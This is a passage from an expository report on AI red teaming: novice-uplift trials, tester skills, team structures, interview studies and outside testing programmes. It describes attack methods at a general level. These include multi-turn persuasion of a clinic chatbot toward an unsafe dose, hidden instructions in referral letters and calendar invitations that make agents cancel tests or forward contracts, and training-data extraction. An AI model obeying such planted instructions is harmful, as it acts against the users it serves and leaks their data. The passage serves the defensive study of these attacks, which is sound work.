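To estimate that share, researchers have to recruit novices before anyone knows who will succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this for laboratory work related to making a virus. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet without AI, and the rest to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial did not measure whether participants could jailbreak them.

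The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a modified virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

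The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% without it, although this difference could be due to chance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62.

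Anyone who imitates novices can learn from why these ones struggled. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice or to ask a better question. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

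The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. It is also risky to apply the result to hacking, because a coding agent can run commands and see at once whether they worked, whereas a chatbot cannot do laboratory work, and it may take days to discover that a cell culture has spoiled. On the other hand, the trial left out difficulties that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

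### Choosing testers for different attackers

A team of only experts will tend to misjudge unskilled attackers. An expert imitating a beginner can keep his requests simple, but he can't easily forget what he knows. When an AI gives him a wrong command, he notices and corrects it, so he reaches a goal that a real beginner might not. He may also overlook the careless or emotional messages that ordinary people send. Some people without technical training also turn out to be strong testers.

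A company that assumes beginners will succeed might block harmless questions from thousands of customers, or spend its money on stopping an unlikely attacker and miss a clerk who is approving refunds for his friends. A group of subject experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated the novices in the study by Hong and colleagues. Before the results came out, they predicted that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks.

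The furniture shop could run its own small trial on a copy of its website with invented customers. It might recruit 40 people with no security training, give half of them a coding agent, and offer everyone a prize for reaching another customer's records within a day. If eight people with the agent succeeded and only one without it did, the agent probably helped. The shop could conclude very little from a result of three against two. Either way, it would have to fix any flaws the participants exploited.

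When an expert finds an attack that no beginner discovered, the team can write down the steps and give them to some of the beginners. If most of them can repeat the attack, it could spread the way a shared jailbreak does, and the shop should treat it as a low-skill attack.

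## Which skills does the job require?

A failure that is obvious to one tester may be invisible to another. Suppose a chain of clinics has a chatbot that answers patients' questions. A hacker might read its advice about a drug and see nothing wrong, while a doctor would see that the advice could kill someone. The doctor might never notice that the clinics' website lets one patient read another's messages.

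### What each kind of expertise can find

A tester skilled at persuasive and inventive prompting can find out what a model will say under pressure. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) describe attacks on AI as closer to social engineering (manipulating people) than to the repeatable exploits of traditional computer security. At the clinics, a tester might try to get the chatbot to approve a dose of painkillers above the safe limit by first asking about the ordinary dose, then mentioning a bad night, a high tolerance and a doctor who once allowed him more.

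Some testers search for attacks systematically because imagination alone can leave gaps. One tester interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) used a kind of spreadsheet, with 10 or 20 ways of attacking a model on one side and characteristics such as race, age and disability on the other. He then tried the combinations to see where the model failed most.

Application security covers the ordinary software around the model. For example, a tester signs in to a clinic's website as one patient, changes the patient number in a request to the server, and checks whether another patient's messages come back. If the application includes an agent, the tester would also check whether an outsider could use the agent's permissions to open a record they aren't allowed to see.

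A tester who knows how developers train models can look for failures that come from the training. If the clinics trained their chatbot further on old messages from patients, it may have memorised some of them. The tester could type the first half of one and see whether the chatbot completes it with the patient's name and illness. Knowledge of machine learning also helps testers interpret their results. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had seen people regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model "12% toxic". That figure is the rate for a single prompt, and the rate for another prompt could be very different.

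Subject knowledge matters most when a wrong answer looks right. A doctor could tell the chatbot that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and ask what she can take for a sore knee. If it suggests ibuprofen, she will know that the combination can cause serious bleeding. A lawyer could pose as a 15-year-old, ask whether the clinic will tell her parents about a visit, and check the answer against local law.

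The developer of a powerful model needs a biologist, who would have less to do at the clinics. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that his team checks models before release for dangerous abilities, such as producing a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. Judging such a recipe takes an expert, as it did when chemists tested GPT-4.

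Siva Kumar also considers psychologists and social scientists critical, because technology companies are better at handling security failures than psychological harm. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees came across such a harm while testing a model meant to act as a counsellor. He described some everyday problems, and the model replied that he should probably kill himself.

Native speakers can find failures that English-speaking testers would miss. A native speaker could describe chest pain or depression in the idioms that patients use at home and check whether a chatbot still recognises an emergency. Members of Microsoft's team speak 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, and Siva Kumar says they also know the cultures of their regions. The team still lacks speakers of most of the world's languages.

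The last skill is clear reporting. A tester who finds that one patient can read another's messages has to write down the exact steps, so that an engineer can repeat them, and explain the danger in terms the clinics' managers understand. Most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had no organised way to store their prompts and results, although many thought they should have one. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's red team, began her career in national security strategy. In The AI Summit's *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025), she credits that work with helping her show product teams how a flaw could cause serious harm a few steps later.

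### Chatbot tests and agent tests

To red team a chatbot that only answers questions, the clinics mainly need prompting skill, subject knowledge and languages. A small team might consist of a good prompter, a doctor and speakers of the patients' main languages, with a lawyer for a day or two. It would also need someone who understands machine learning to decide how often to repeat each question, and a security specialist to check the website, each for a few days.

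Suppose the clinics then turn the chatbot into an agent that reads referral letters, looks up records, changes appointments and sends messages. The red team wants to know whether a forged letter could make the agent cancel another patient's blood test. The security specialist works out how an outsider could submit such a letter, and whether the agent's account can change any patient's appointments. The prompter writes an instruction to cancel the test and disguises it as a normal part of the letter. A programmer who understands machine learning builds a copy of the system with invented patients and runs the attack several hundred times.

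The doctor is still needed because some cancellations matter far more than others. She might choose the regular blood test of a patient on warfarin, who could bleed dangerously if nobody noticed that the dose was too high. The report also becomes harder to write, because one engineer may be responsible for incoming letters and another for the agent's permissions, and each has to understand what to fix.

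One person can have several of these skills, but few people have all of them. Google partly addresses this by having teams work together. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, its AI specialists regularly work with the company's traditional red team, which might first break into an internal system so that the specialists can attack an AI product from there.

### The first people to attack language models

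The work looked much less technical when it began. Formal red teams for language models barely existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but people immediately started sharing ways to make it misbehave. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who did this kind of work. They approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others.

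The group included professors, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and at least four had no degree. Some attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One, who had performed improvised comedy, enjoyed publishing his results and seeing how people responded, and another hoped to be hired.

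Many also worried about what the technology could do, though they disagreed about which harms mattered. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press attention, was the most serious problem. They more often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into any system that relied on ordinary language.

In a study by Inie and colleagues, red teamers worked mostly by intuition and trial and error. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and they borrowed and adapted each other's ideas. One compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. The researchers call this approach an "alchemist mindset" because people mixed things together and kept what worked without knowing why.

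At first, the professionals did not have a much better method than Twitter users. One said their team began with an academic framework, then started over and did what those users were doing. Siva Kumar similarly remembers that when his team at Microsoft got early access to GPT-4 in 2022, the tools and procedures it had built for older systems suddenly didn't work.

These interviews are good evidence that people without technical training could find failures in early chatbots. They can't show what share of such people would succeed, because the researchers sought out people already known for their jailbreaks. A user study by Yu and colleagues, which Inie and colleagues cite, gives better evidence on that question. Its 92 participants came from different backgrounds, and those without special training could jailbreak models effectively. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaks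 more highly tended to do better, so practice seems to have mattered even then.

The sample was also mostly male. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview. The researchers suggest that fewer women than men enjoy tinkering with technology, but they didn't test this, and the eight refusals could account for much of the imbalance.

### Gray Swan's account of the change

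Gray Swan opened its first public testing platform in September 2024, when most AI products were still chatbots. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that the platform's best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. He said that testing agents now takes significantly more technical expertise, because someone has to configure the test environment and plant the attack where the agent will find it. As a result, he said, fewer people are both able and willing to test the leading models.

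This account comes from one company, Gray Swan, which sells such testing and benefits if customers believe that good testers are scarce. Its community on the messaging service Discord grew to about 15,000 people and hasn't shrunk, although Fredrikson said that keeping them interested had taken a lot of work. Membership of a chat group is a poor measure of how many people can attack an agent, so this figure doesn't confirm or contradict his claim.

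People may also have lost interest because jailbreaking has become harder. In 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, so a talented amateur may now spend many evenings without succeeding. This would shrink the pool of testers even if agents required no extra technical skill.

Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could probably go from no experience to "pretty competent" without years of practice. Gray Swan has a reason to encourage newcomers because it needs them for its contests, but Google's experience supports his view. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics, and that the ability to think like an attacker matters most. A newcomer can also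 avoid much of the technical work if an engineer sets up the environment. The Melbourne lawyer could presumably write a persuasive hidden instruction for the clinics' referral letter without knowing how to build the test system.

### Who gets the jobs

Microsoft's AI Red Team has recruited more widely as its work has changed. Ray writes in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* that the team's original cybersecurity experts later began working with researchers studying AI's potential harm to society, and that the team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Siva Kumar says the team also has experts on bioweapons and social psychology, military veterans, people who have been in prison and people who did not graduate from college.

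Westerhoff, who studied cognitive neuroscience, uses what she knows about people to get ideas for attacks. People are very good at recognising faces when the eyes are visible, for example, so she might cover the eyes in a picture and see whether an AI system then does something it shouldn't. Models don't have to resemble people exactly for this to give her useful ideas.

Other testers have more conventional backgrounds. Amanda Minnich, a research manager on the same team, has a first degree in biology and a doctorate in computer science, according to Microsoft Ignite's *Amanda Minnich*. She previously used machine learning to classify malicious software and looked for election interference at Twitter, according to Black Hat's *Amanda Minnich*. The co-leader of AI red teaming at Salesforce, a business software company, has a background in penetration testing and cloud security, according to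 CyberRisk Alliance's *Jason Ross*. Companies and conferences publish such profiles partly to promote their speakers. They show who gets hired, but not whether a mixed team finds more failures than a team of security specialists.

Recent job advertisements put more weight on security experience. The table compares Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* and Google's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026). The Google advertisement appeared on an outside jobs board.

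| Job | Security experience | AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, product safeguards | Penetration testing, red teaming or application security | Jailbreaking models and finding prompt injections in agents |
| OpenAI, cyber red team | Deep, or a working knowledge for an expert in model evaluation | Deep, or a working knowledge for an expert in security |
| OpenAI, agent products | At least seven years, with skill in code review and cloud systems | Finding and fixing security flaws in AI systems |
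| Google, agent red team | Five years, which may instead be in attacks on machine learning | Work with large language models |

Anthropic also requires experience building automated tests and a public record of work, such as blog posts or reports of software flaws. It considers experience in machine-learning security helpful but not essential. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for clear communication. For the job on agent products, OpenAI wants reports that give the steps to reproduce a flaw, its likely impact and a practical fix.

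In OpenAI's cyber job, security is also the subject the tester needs to know. The tester has to judge whether a model's help would make a real difference to an attacker, given what he could already get elsewhere. A model might break OpenAI's policy by explaining a well-known hacking tool and still add very little danger.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions medicine, law or foreign languages in these advertisements. But four advertisements are a small sample, and all are for security jobs. A developer may hire doctors and linguists under other titles, or use them as outside testers. Employers also tend to describe an ideal candidate, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. Even so, a lawyer whose only relevant skill was jailbreaking chatbots would probably struggle to get any of these four jobs.

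## How do companies organise their own red teams?

A company that has hired a hacker, a doctor and a linguist for its red team still has to decide whom they report to. Reporting to the manager whose product they test lets that manager overrule them, but if they report to someone else, they may not hear about the product until it is nearly finished.

Companies often treat red teaming as confidential, so researchers have few chances to observe it, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on 22 interviews. Most public accounts therefore come from the companies themselves. Microsoft, for example, has described its own arrangement in some detail.

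### Four places to put a red team

The table compares four common arrangements. It describes a typical case, and a particular company could differ.

| Arrangement | Independence | Product knowledge | Speed | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI red team | High | Limited at first, since it has to learn each product | Slow when many products are waiting | Depends on whether senior people act on its findings |
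| Cyber red team that also covers AI | High | Good on networks and accounts, weaker on models and harmful content | Slow for a full exercise | Often strong for security flaws, weaker for harmful content |
| Testers inside a product team | Low, since they share the product's manager and deadline | High | Fast enough to test a change the same day | Little, unless the manager agrees |
| Frontier-risk team | Usually separate from products, but still part of a company that wants to release the model | High on the model, low on applications | Slow, since tests may need weeks of expert work | Potentially great, if company policy ties release to its results |

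Microsoft has a central red team that tests its highest-risk systems and models before release, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing published by the OECD. In 2023 the company committed to independent red teaming of all its high-risk AI systems. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that the team had tested every flagship Copilot and every release of the Phi models. A team that tests so many products can recognise a flaw it has already found in another product.

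Google comes closer to the second arrangement, since its AI specialists regularly work with its traditional red team. The flaws that NVIDIA's AI red team keeps finding help explain why a company might want this. A cyber red team would recognise most of them, including badly copied permissions and code that runs without isolation, but it might have nobody who could judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal customer.

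Inside product teams, red teaming is often a part-time job. According to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), policy analysts, product managers and subject experts increasingly share the work with AI researchers, although they may be unfamiliar with the language of hostile prompts. Red teaming also competes for time with the team's other work before a release. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) add in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees may not be able to refuse when their company asks them to do it. Anthropic's advertisement for a red teamer on product safeguards and OpenAI's for a security engineer on agent products suggest that some product teams also hire specialists, but the advertisements don't show how independent those specialists would be.

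A frontier-risk team tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, regardless of which product contains it. OpenAI's cyber red team does this kind of work. Anthropic and OpenAI paused work over concerns about dangerous capabilities in the summer of 2026, but they did so after real break-ins, so the pauses are weak evidence that a red team's warning alone would have been enough to stop work.

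Companies can combine these arrangements. Microsoft's central team also checks models for dangerous abilities. A company that makes an email assistant might have its product testers try every new version and call in a central team before a major release.

### One finding, from discovery to release

Suppose the company plans to release a new version of its assistant in four weeks. The new version can read calendar invitations and forward attachments. A tester on the central red team finds that hidden text in an invitation can make the assistant forward the user's latest contract to a stranger. The attack works in 9 of 150 trials, or 6%. The tester records the exact invitation, the assistant's version and its permissions.

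The two teams then have to agree on a severity rating. The product manager suggests "medium", because the attack fails 94% of the time. The red team points out that invitations are free to send and that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. An attacker who sent one to each of 1,000 employees could expect to get about 60 contracts. The teams settle on "high", which under the company's rules blocks the release until the engineers fix the flaw or a named executive accepts the risk in writing.

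According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the severity of most traditional security flaws is straightforward to assess, but rating harmful content requires a detailed policy. Microsoft's team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for psychological and social harms. The guidelines describe situations to test, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and list the possible harms to users by severity. They should help testers with no training in psychology give ratings that a psychologist would accept.

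The product's engineers fix the problem in three days by making the assistant ask the user before it forwards anything. They could instead ask the model's developer to make the model more resistant to hidden instructions, but that might take months.

The red team then repeats the original attack. The model still tries to forward the contract in 10 of 150 trials, and the new approval step stops it every time. But the testers also write new invitations, and one makes the assistant describe the forwarding as "confirming your attendance". When they test this invitation on 20 colleagues, seven click "approve". The engineers change the approval window so that ordinary software, which the model can't influence, shows the file's name and the recipient's address. In a test with 20 different colleagues, one still approves.

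The release decision goes to a reviewer who works for neither team. She chooses to release the assistant on time with forwarding to outside addresses switched off, rather than delay the launch or accept the remaining risk. The red team also turns the two invitations into automatic tests for every later version. Microsoft's RAMPART tool turns red-team findings into repeatable tests like these, according to IT Brief Australia.

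Published cases seldom cover this whole path. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the flaw in the outdated video program and its repair, but not a severity rating or a retest. Microsoft briefly outlines a longer path for Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites. The developers identified prompt injection and loss of privacy as risks, tested realistic attacks and added several layers of defence. They then launched the feature as a preview, with controls for users and a way to collect their feedback.

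### Why Microsoft's red team leaves the repairs to others

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their team's job is only to identify risks, while product teams have the resources to develop fixes. They don't argue for this rule at length, but it has some obvious advantages. The product's engineers know the code and will have to maintain it. A red team that designed a fix would have a reason to go easy on it in the retest. A central team that fixed every flaw it found would have much less time to look for others.

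Red teaming is therefore only the first step. Microsoft says that other groups then measure, manage and govern the risks. Its *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a central review that evaluates and approves releases, partly on the basis of red-team findings. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that a central process checks before release that teams have dealt with the risks appropriately. Under this formal process, the red team can give evidence to the people who decide on a release, but it can't stop a product itself.

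A finding can still go unfixed because the people who understand the danger don't control the engineers' time. In the email example, the calendar team might think the flaw belongs to the email team, and the email team might blame the model. If the argument lasts three weeks, the red team may have moved on to another product by the time a fix is ready to retest. The company can reduce this risk by giving each finding one owner and a deadline, and by reporting missed deadlines to the release reviewer. This will not help much if the reviewer's bonus depends on launching on time.

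### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues think companies should stop treating AI red teaming as a separate discipline. They want cyber red teams to add AI experts, or AI red teams to add security experts, so one group can attack a whole system as a real attacker would.

Sinha and colleagues base their case partly on habits that cyber red teams have developed over decades. Before a test, the red team and the target organisation agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the threat model, the legal protections and the way to report flaws. Afterwards, the red team has to demonstrate each flaw and argue fairly for its importance, and the organisation has to work on a fix. AI red teams often lack such agreements. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract a model's training data. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed the problem,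 but Google later released models with the same flaw, which better coordination might have prevented.

Cyber red teams also have better tools. Collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit let testers combine many well-maintained programs, whereas much of the open-source software for AI red teaming is research code that nobody regularly updates. Cybersecurity has also adapted to large changes before, including the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, and its engineers are used to flaws that nobody can fully repair. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block the known attacks and make new ones harder.

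Critics of this view reply that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that real attackers ignore the distinction. That is convincing when an attacker uses prompt injection to steal a file, but much less so when a lonely teenager asks a chatbot for advice and gets a cruel answer, because there is no attacker for a red team to imitate.

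Sinha and colleagues accept that cyber red teams mainly consider harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. They advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons. Gillespie and colleagues are concerned with the earlier decision of which harms to look for. Early social media companies often left this decision to their own engineers and other employees, who followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". As a result, the companies often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI companies could repeat the mistake, because their red teamers may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and the companies may not reward such training.

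Gillespie and colleagues did not study particular red teams for their essay, or use internal information from Microsoft, where they work. Their comparison with social media is therefore a plausible warning, but it doesn't prove that AI red teams overlook the same people. It does suggest a weakness in Sinha and colleagues' advice, because a psychologist who arrives after the team has chosen its tests can judge the replies but can't add tests the team missed.

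This is a reason to give such experts a say from the beginning, which a company can do within a single team. Microsoft, for example, has one red team that tests for both security flaws and harm to society.

### Interviews with 17 practitioners in China

Company accounts tend to describe how red teaming should work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a less flattering picture, based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They included employees of technology companies, outside contractors, university researchers, a product manager and an expert in crisis management. The team sizes that participants gave ranged from 4 to 50 people.

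The line between red and blue teams was often unclear. One participant planned attacks, carried them out, analysed the results and recommended repairs. This saves staff and time, but it can make the attacks predictable. Another participant said that red teamers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for flaws suggested by that training and became less creative. A third participant's manager told the team to avoid published attacks, assuming that the engineers would already have fixed them. This is risky, because a team that never tries old attacks can't find out whether the fixes work.

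Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after the software was built, and four said it started just before the public release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed launch date, which helps to explain why managers resisted. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. In another project, testers got into a weather-forecasting system through a back door, paused the sensors connected to its AI, and made the system produce false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might be useful for publicity on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

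Some companies aimed only to satisfy the regulator. A tester on a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such a test is easy to check, but it misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed term. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would pursue the least compliant. The developers of a therapy chatbot took more care and arranged for a human counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress.

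Few participants used research on the people who would use the product. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were protecting, the answers were vague, such as teenagers or "only consumers". One company recruited particularly aggressive users for its red team, which helped it understand attackers better but not vulnerable customers. Asking professionals didn't fully solve the problem either. Psychologists advised the makers of the therapy chatbot, but users became impatient with the long questionnaires that work in a clinic, so the company shortened them.

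Participants also distrusted the available automated tools. Eleven of 15 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on them, complaining that they were inaccurate or didn't meet the team's needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many ways so that his small team could attack on a larger scale.

Red teams often had little status. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A female participant said managers had gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women, because men had complained about its effects on them and managers thought women were less likely to quit.

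These interviews are good evidence that such problems occur, but not of how common the problems are. The researchers found people through social networks and then asked them to suggest others, so some participants may have known each other. More than half had done red teaming for less than a year, only two were women, and five were university researchers who may know little about release decisions. The study also left out people whose work didn't concern harm to users, so it is weaker evidence about security teams. Some of the most striking stories come from one person, without the manager's account. Keyword lists from government agencies may be much less important in other countries, although a manager anywhere may dislike a finding that delays a launch.

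### The strain of the work

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study gave no formal psychological support to their red teamers, who may spend hours getting a model to produce violent, racist or sexual material and then have to read it closely enough to describe it.

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who did red teaming, content moderation or data labelling in the summer of 2023, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. The red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most of the whole group reported at least 30. But red teamers had the extra burden of producing the material themselves. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. The researchers also found that people could feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a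 model misbehave.

Across all 67 workers, those who spent more hours with the content tended to sleep worse. The link was somewhat stronger for long periods without a break (a correlation of 0.43) than for total weekly hours (0.36). This doesn't prove the content caused the poor sleep, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. But employers still have a reason to limit the length of a session as well as the number of hours in a week.

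An imaginary conversation with a machine can upset someone who knows that it isn't real. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a virtual reality experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she didn't exist. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

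Some workers in Zhang and colleagues' study already had protections. One red teamer liked using a prepared list of hostile prompts because he could tell himself that he hadn't thought of them. Moderators and labellers could blur images, block out faces or turn off the sound, but these tools do little for someone who has to read and write text. Everyone in the survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers used it. One worker called the sessions a waste because the rules didn't allow him to discuss problems outside work.

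Pendse and colleagues borrow other ideas from professions with similar strains. Actors who play disturbing characters use routines to leave the role behind. A red teamer who poses as an extremist could likewise use a separate computer profile for the attacks, close it afterwards and talk to colleagues about how the work felt. Managers could vary people's assignments and tell them which fixes their findings led to. They could also use counsellors from outside the company, since some content moderators feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer.

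Pendse and colleagues did not test these proposals on red teamers, and the evidence from content moderators is mixed. In one study they cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental-health services were not clearly better off. That could be because the most distressed people were the most likely to seek help.

Protecting testers can also conflict with finding failures. One of Zhang and colleagues' red teamers said that an all-white, all-male team would miss things, but that repeatedly seeing insults about one's own group could do lasting harm. A manager who always gives the racist material to the only Black tester may get better findings but also harm that tester. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teamers need to be able to step away from disturbing material, which requires either someone else who can take over the test or a company willing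 to let it wait.

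## What work goes to outside testers?

Few companies can keep a virologist, a Telugu-speaking doctor and a specialist in invoice fraud on their red team all year. It makes more sense to bring them in for the weeks when a product needs them. A public contest may also attract thousands of outside testers. Outsiders have less reason than employees to care whether a product launches on time.

Ahmad and colleagues, who describe OpenAI's use of outside testers, write that independent experts can strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". How much outside testers reduce these conflicts depends on who pays them, who decides what they test and who decides what the public learns. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using internal teams when trade secrets or legal problems make outside testing impractical, and for a first look at a new model, so that outside testers know where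 to start.

### Five kinds of outside tester

Suppose the maker of the email assistant plans a version that can pay invoices. The company could invite an expert to test it, such as an investigator who has spent years on invoice fraud. She would know what a convincing fake invoice looks like and which checks a busy accounts department skips. But the company chose her, and one person can try only so many things in two weeks.

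A specialist firm brings a team, its own tools and experience with other companies' products. It can test every new version, which few invited experts would have time to do. But a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to soften its criticism, especially in anything it publishes.

A public contest offers prizes to anyone who can make a product fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 8.5 million conversations in the company's 19 contests since September 2024, far more than a group of invited experts could hold. But contestants choose targets for the prize money, and a company can't easily show thousands of strangers an unreleased product.

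A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw, usually in a product already on sale. The company pays only for results and keeps receiving reports after the launch, but by then its customers face the same flaws. It also has to decide in advance what it will pay for, which is easier when a flaw is simple to check, such as an assistant paying a forged invoice, than when it is hard to judge, such as an assistant being unkind. Bounties can still cover more than security. Twitter, for example, ran a bounty challenge for algorithmic bias in 2021.

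Government institutes concentrate on the most capable models and the most serious kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They need access to developers' models, but not developers' money. The email assistant would probably never interest them, although the model inside it might.

The table gives typical terms, which vary from one contract to another.

| Tester | Access | Payment | Secrecy and publication |
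|---|---|---|---|
| Invited expert | Unreleased versions, sometimes without safeguards | A fee from the developer | Confidential before release; the developer usually decides what to publish |
| Specialist firm | Whatever the contract allows, which may include code | A contract with the developer | Confidential unless the contract lets the firm publish |
| Public contestant | Usually a model with its safeguards on, in a simulated environment | A prize for success and nothing for failure | No sharing during the contest; the organiser usually publishes overall results |
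| Bounty hunter | The product on sale | A reward for each flaw the company accepts | Often secret until the company has repaired the flaw |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Public money | Can publish, but may hold back dangerous details and needs to keep developers' goodwill |

### How OpenAI works with invited experts

OpenAI begins by choosing the testers. Its own staff set the first priorities, because they have seen the model's early results. Ideally, they attach questions to each area about what could go wrong, for whom, and who or what would cause it. The outside testers can then add to the list or narrow it. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and stereotypes. OpenAI's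 *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists jailbreaks, plans for real-world attacks and help with AI research among the areas for the o1 models.

OpenAI then decides which version the testers will see. A model without safeguards gives an early idea of what harm the technology could do if misused. But it may be awkward to use and less helpful than the finished model, so a poor answer doesn't prove that the danger is small. A version with some safeguards lets testers see what it refuses. One with nearly all of them lets testers attack the filters too, although it may still lack the monitoring that catches abusive accounts. Only the released product has all the safeguards, including monitoring, and by then the public is using it. A campaign may therefore use several versions.

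OpenAI then prepares instructions and an interface for the testers. When it is looking for unknown risks, it often tells them to explore as they like. For a narrower test, it may give them a threat model and a fixed format for their findings. A programmer can send thousands of requests through a direct connection to the model, while testers using the ordinary product see what a customer would. OpenAI has also used an interface that shows several replies to the same request side by side. Testers record each request and reply, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why.

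Finally, OpenAI's staff turn the findings into repeatable tests. They have to decide whether each example breaks an existing policy, and sometimes no policy covers it. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This could help a fraudster, and it was also not how the product should behave. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that checks whether the model has drifted from its preset voice.

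The process for DALL-E 3 was more elaborate. In that product, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator sees it. Testers had found ways to get sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images that could spread misinformation. OpenAI gave GPT-4 their requests as examples and had it write many more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable. OpenAI could repeat this test easily, but even hundreds of variations on one expert's request would test only that expert's idea.

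Ahmad and colleagues admit six limits of outside testing. Findings go out of date when the developer changes the model. The work takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may be unable to do it on this scale. It can also harm the testers psychologically. A new jailbreak may leak and help real attackers. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and must work harder to get a dangerous one. Testers with research or business interests see a model before their rivals do, which may give them an unfair advantage.

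Early access also weakens the testers' independence. A biologist who benefits from it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI so that it invites her again. OpenAI also chooses the testers, the version they test and their first priorities, and decides which findings to disclose. The method is therefore better at bringing in outside knowledge than at providing an outside check. Ahmad and colleagues partly accept this, since they want outsiders to set the thresholds for acceptable risk and developers to be accountable for what red teams find.

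### Gray Swan's October 2026 contest

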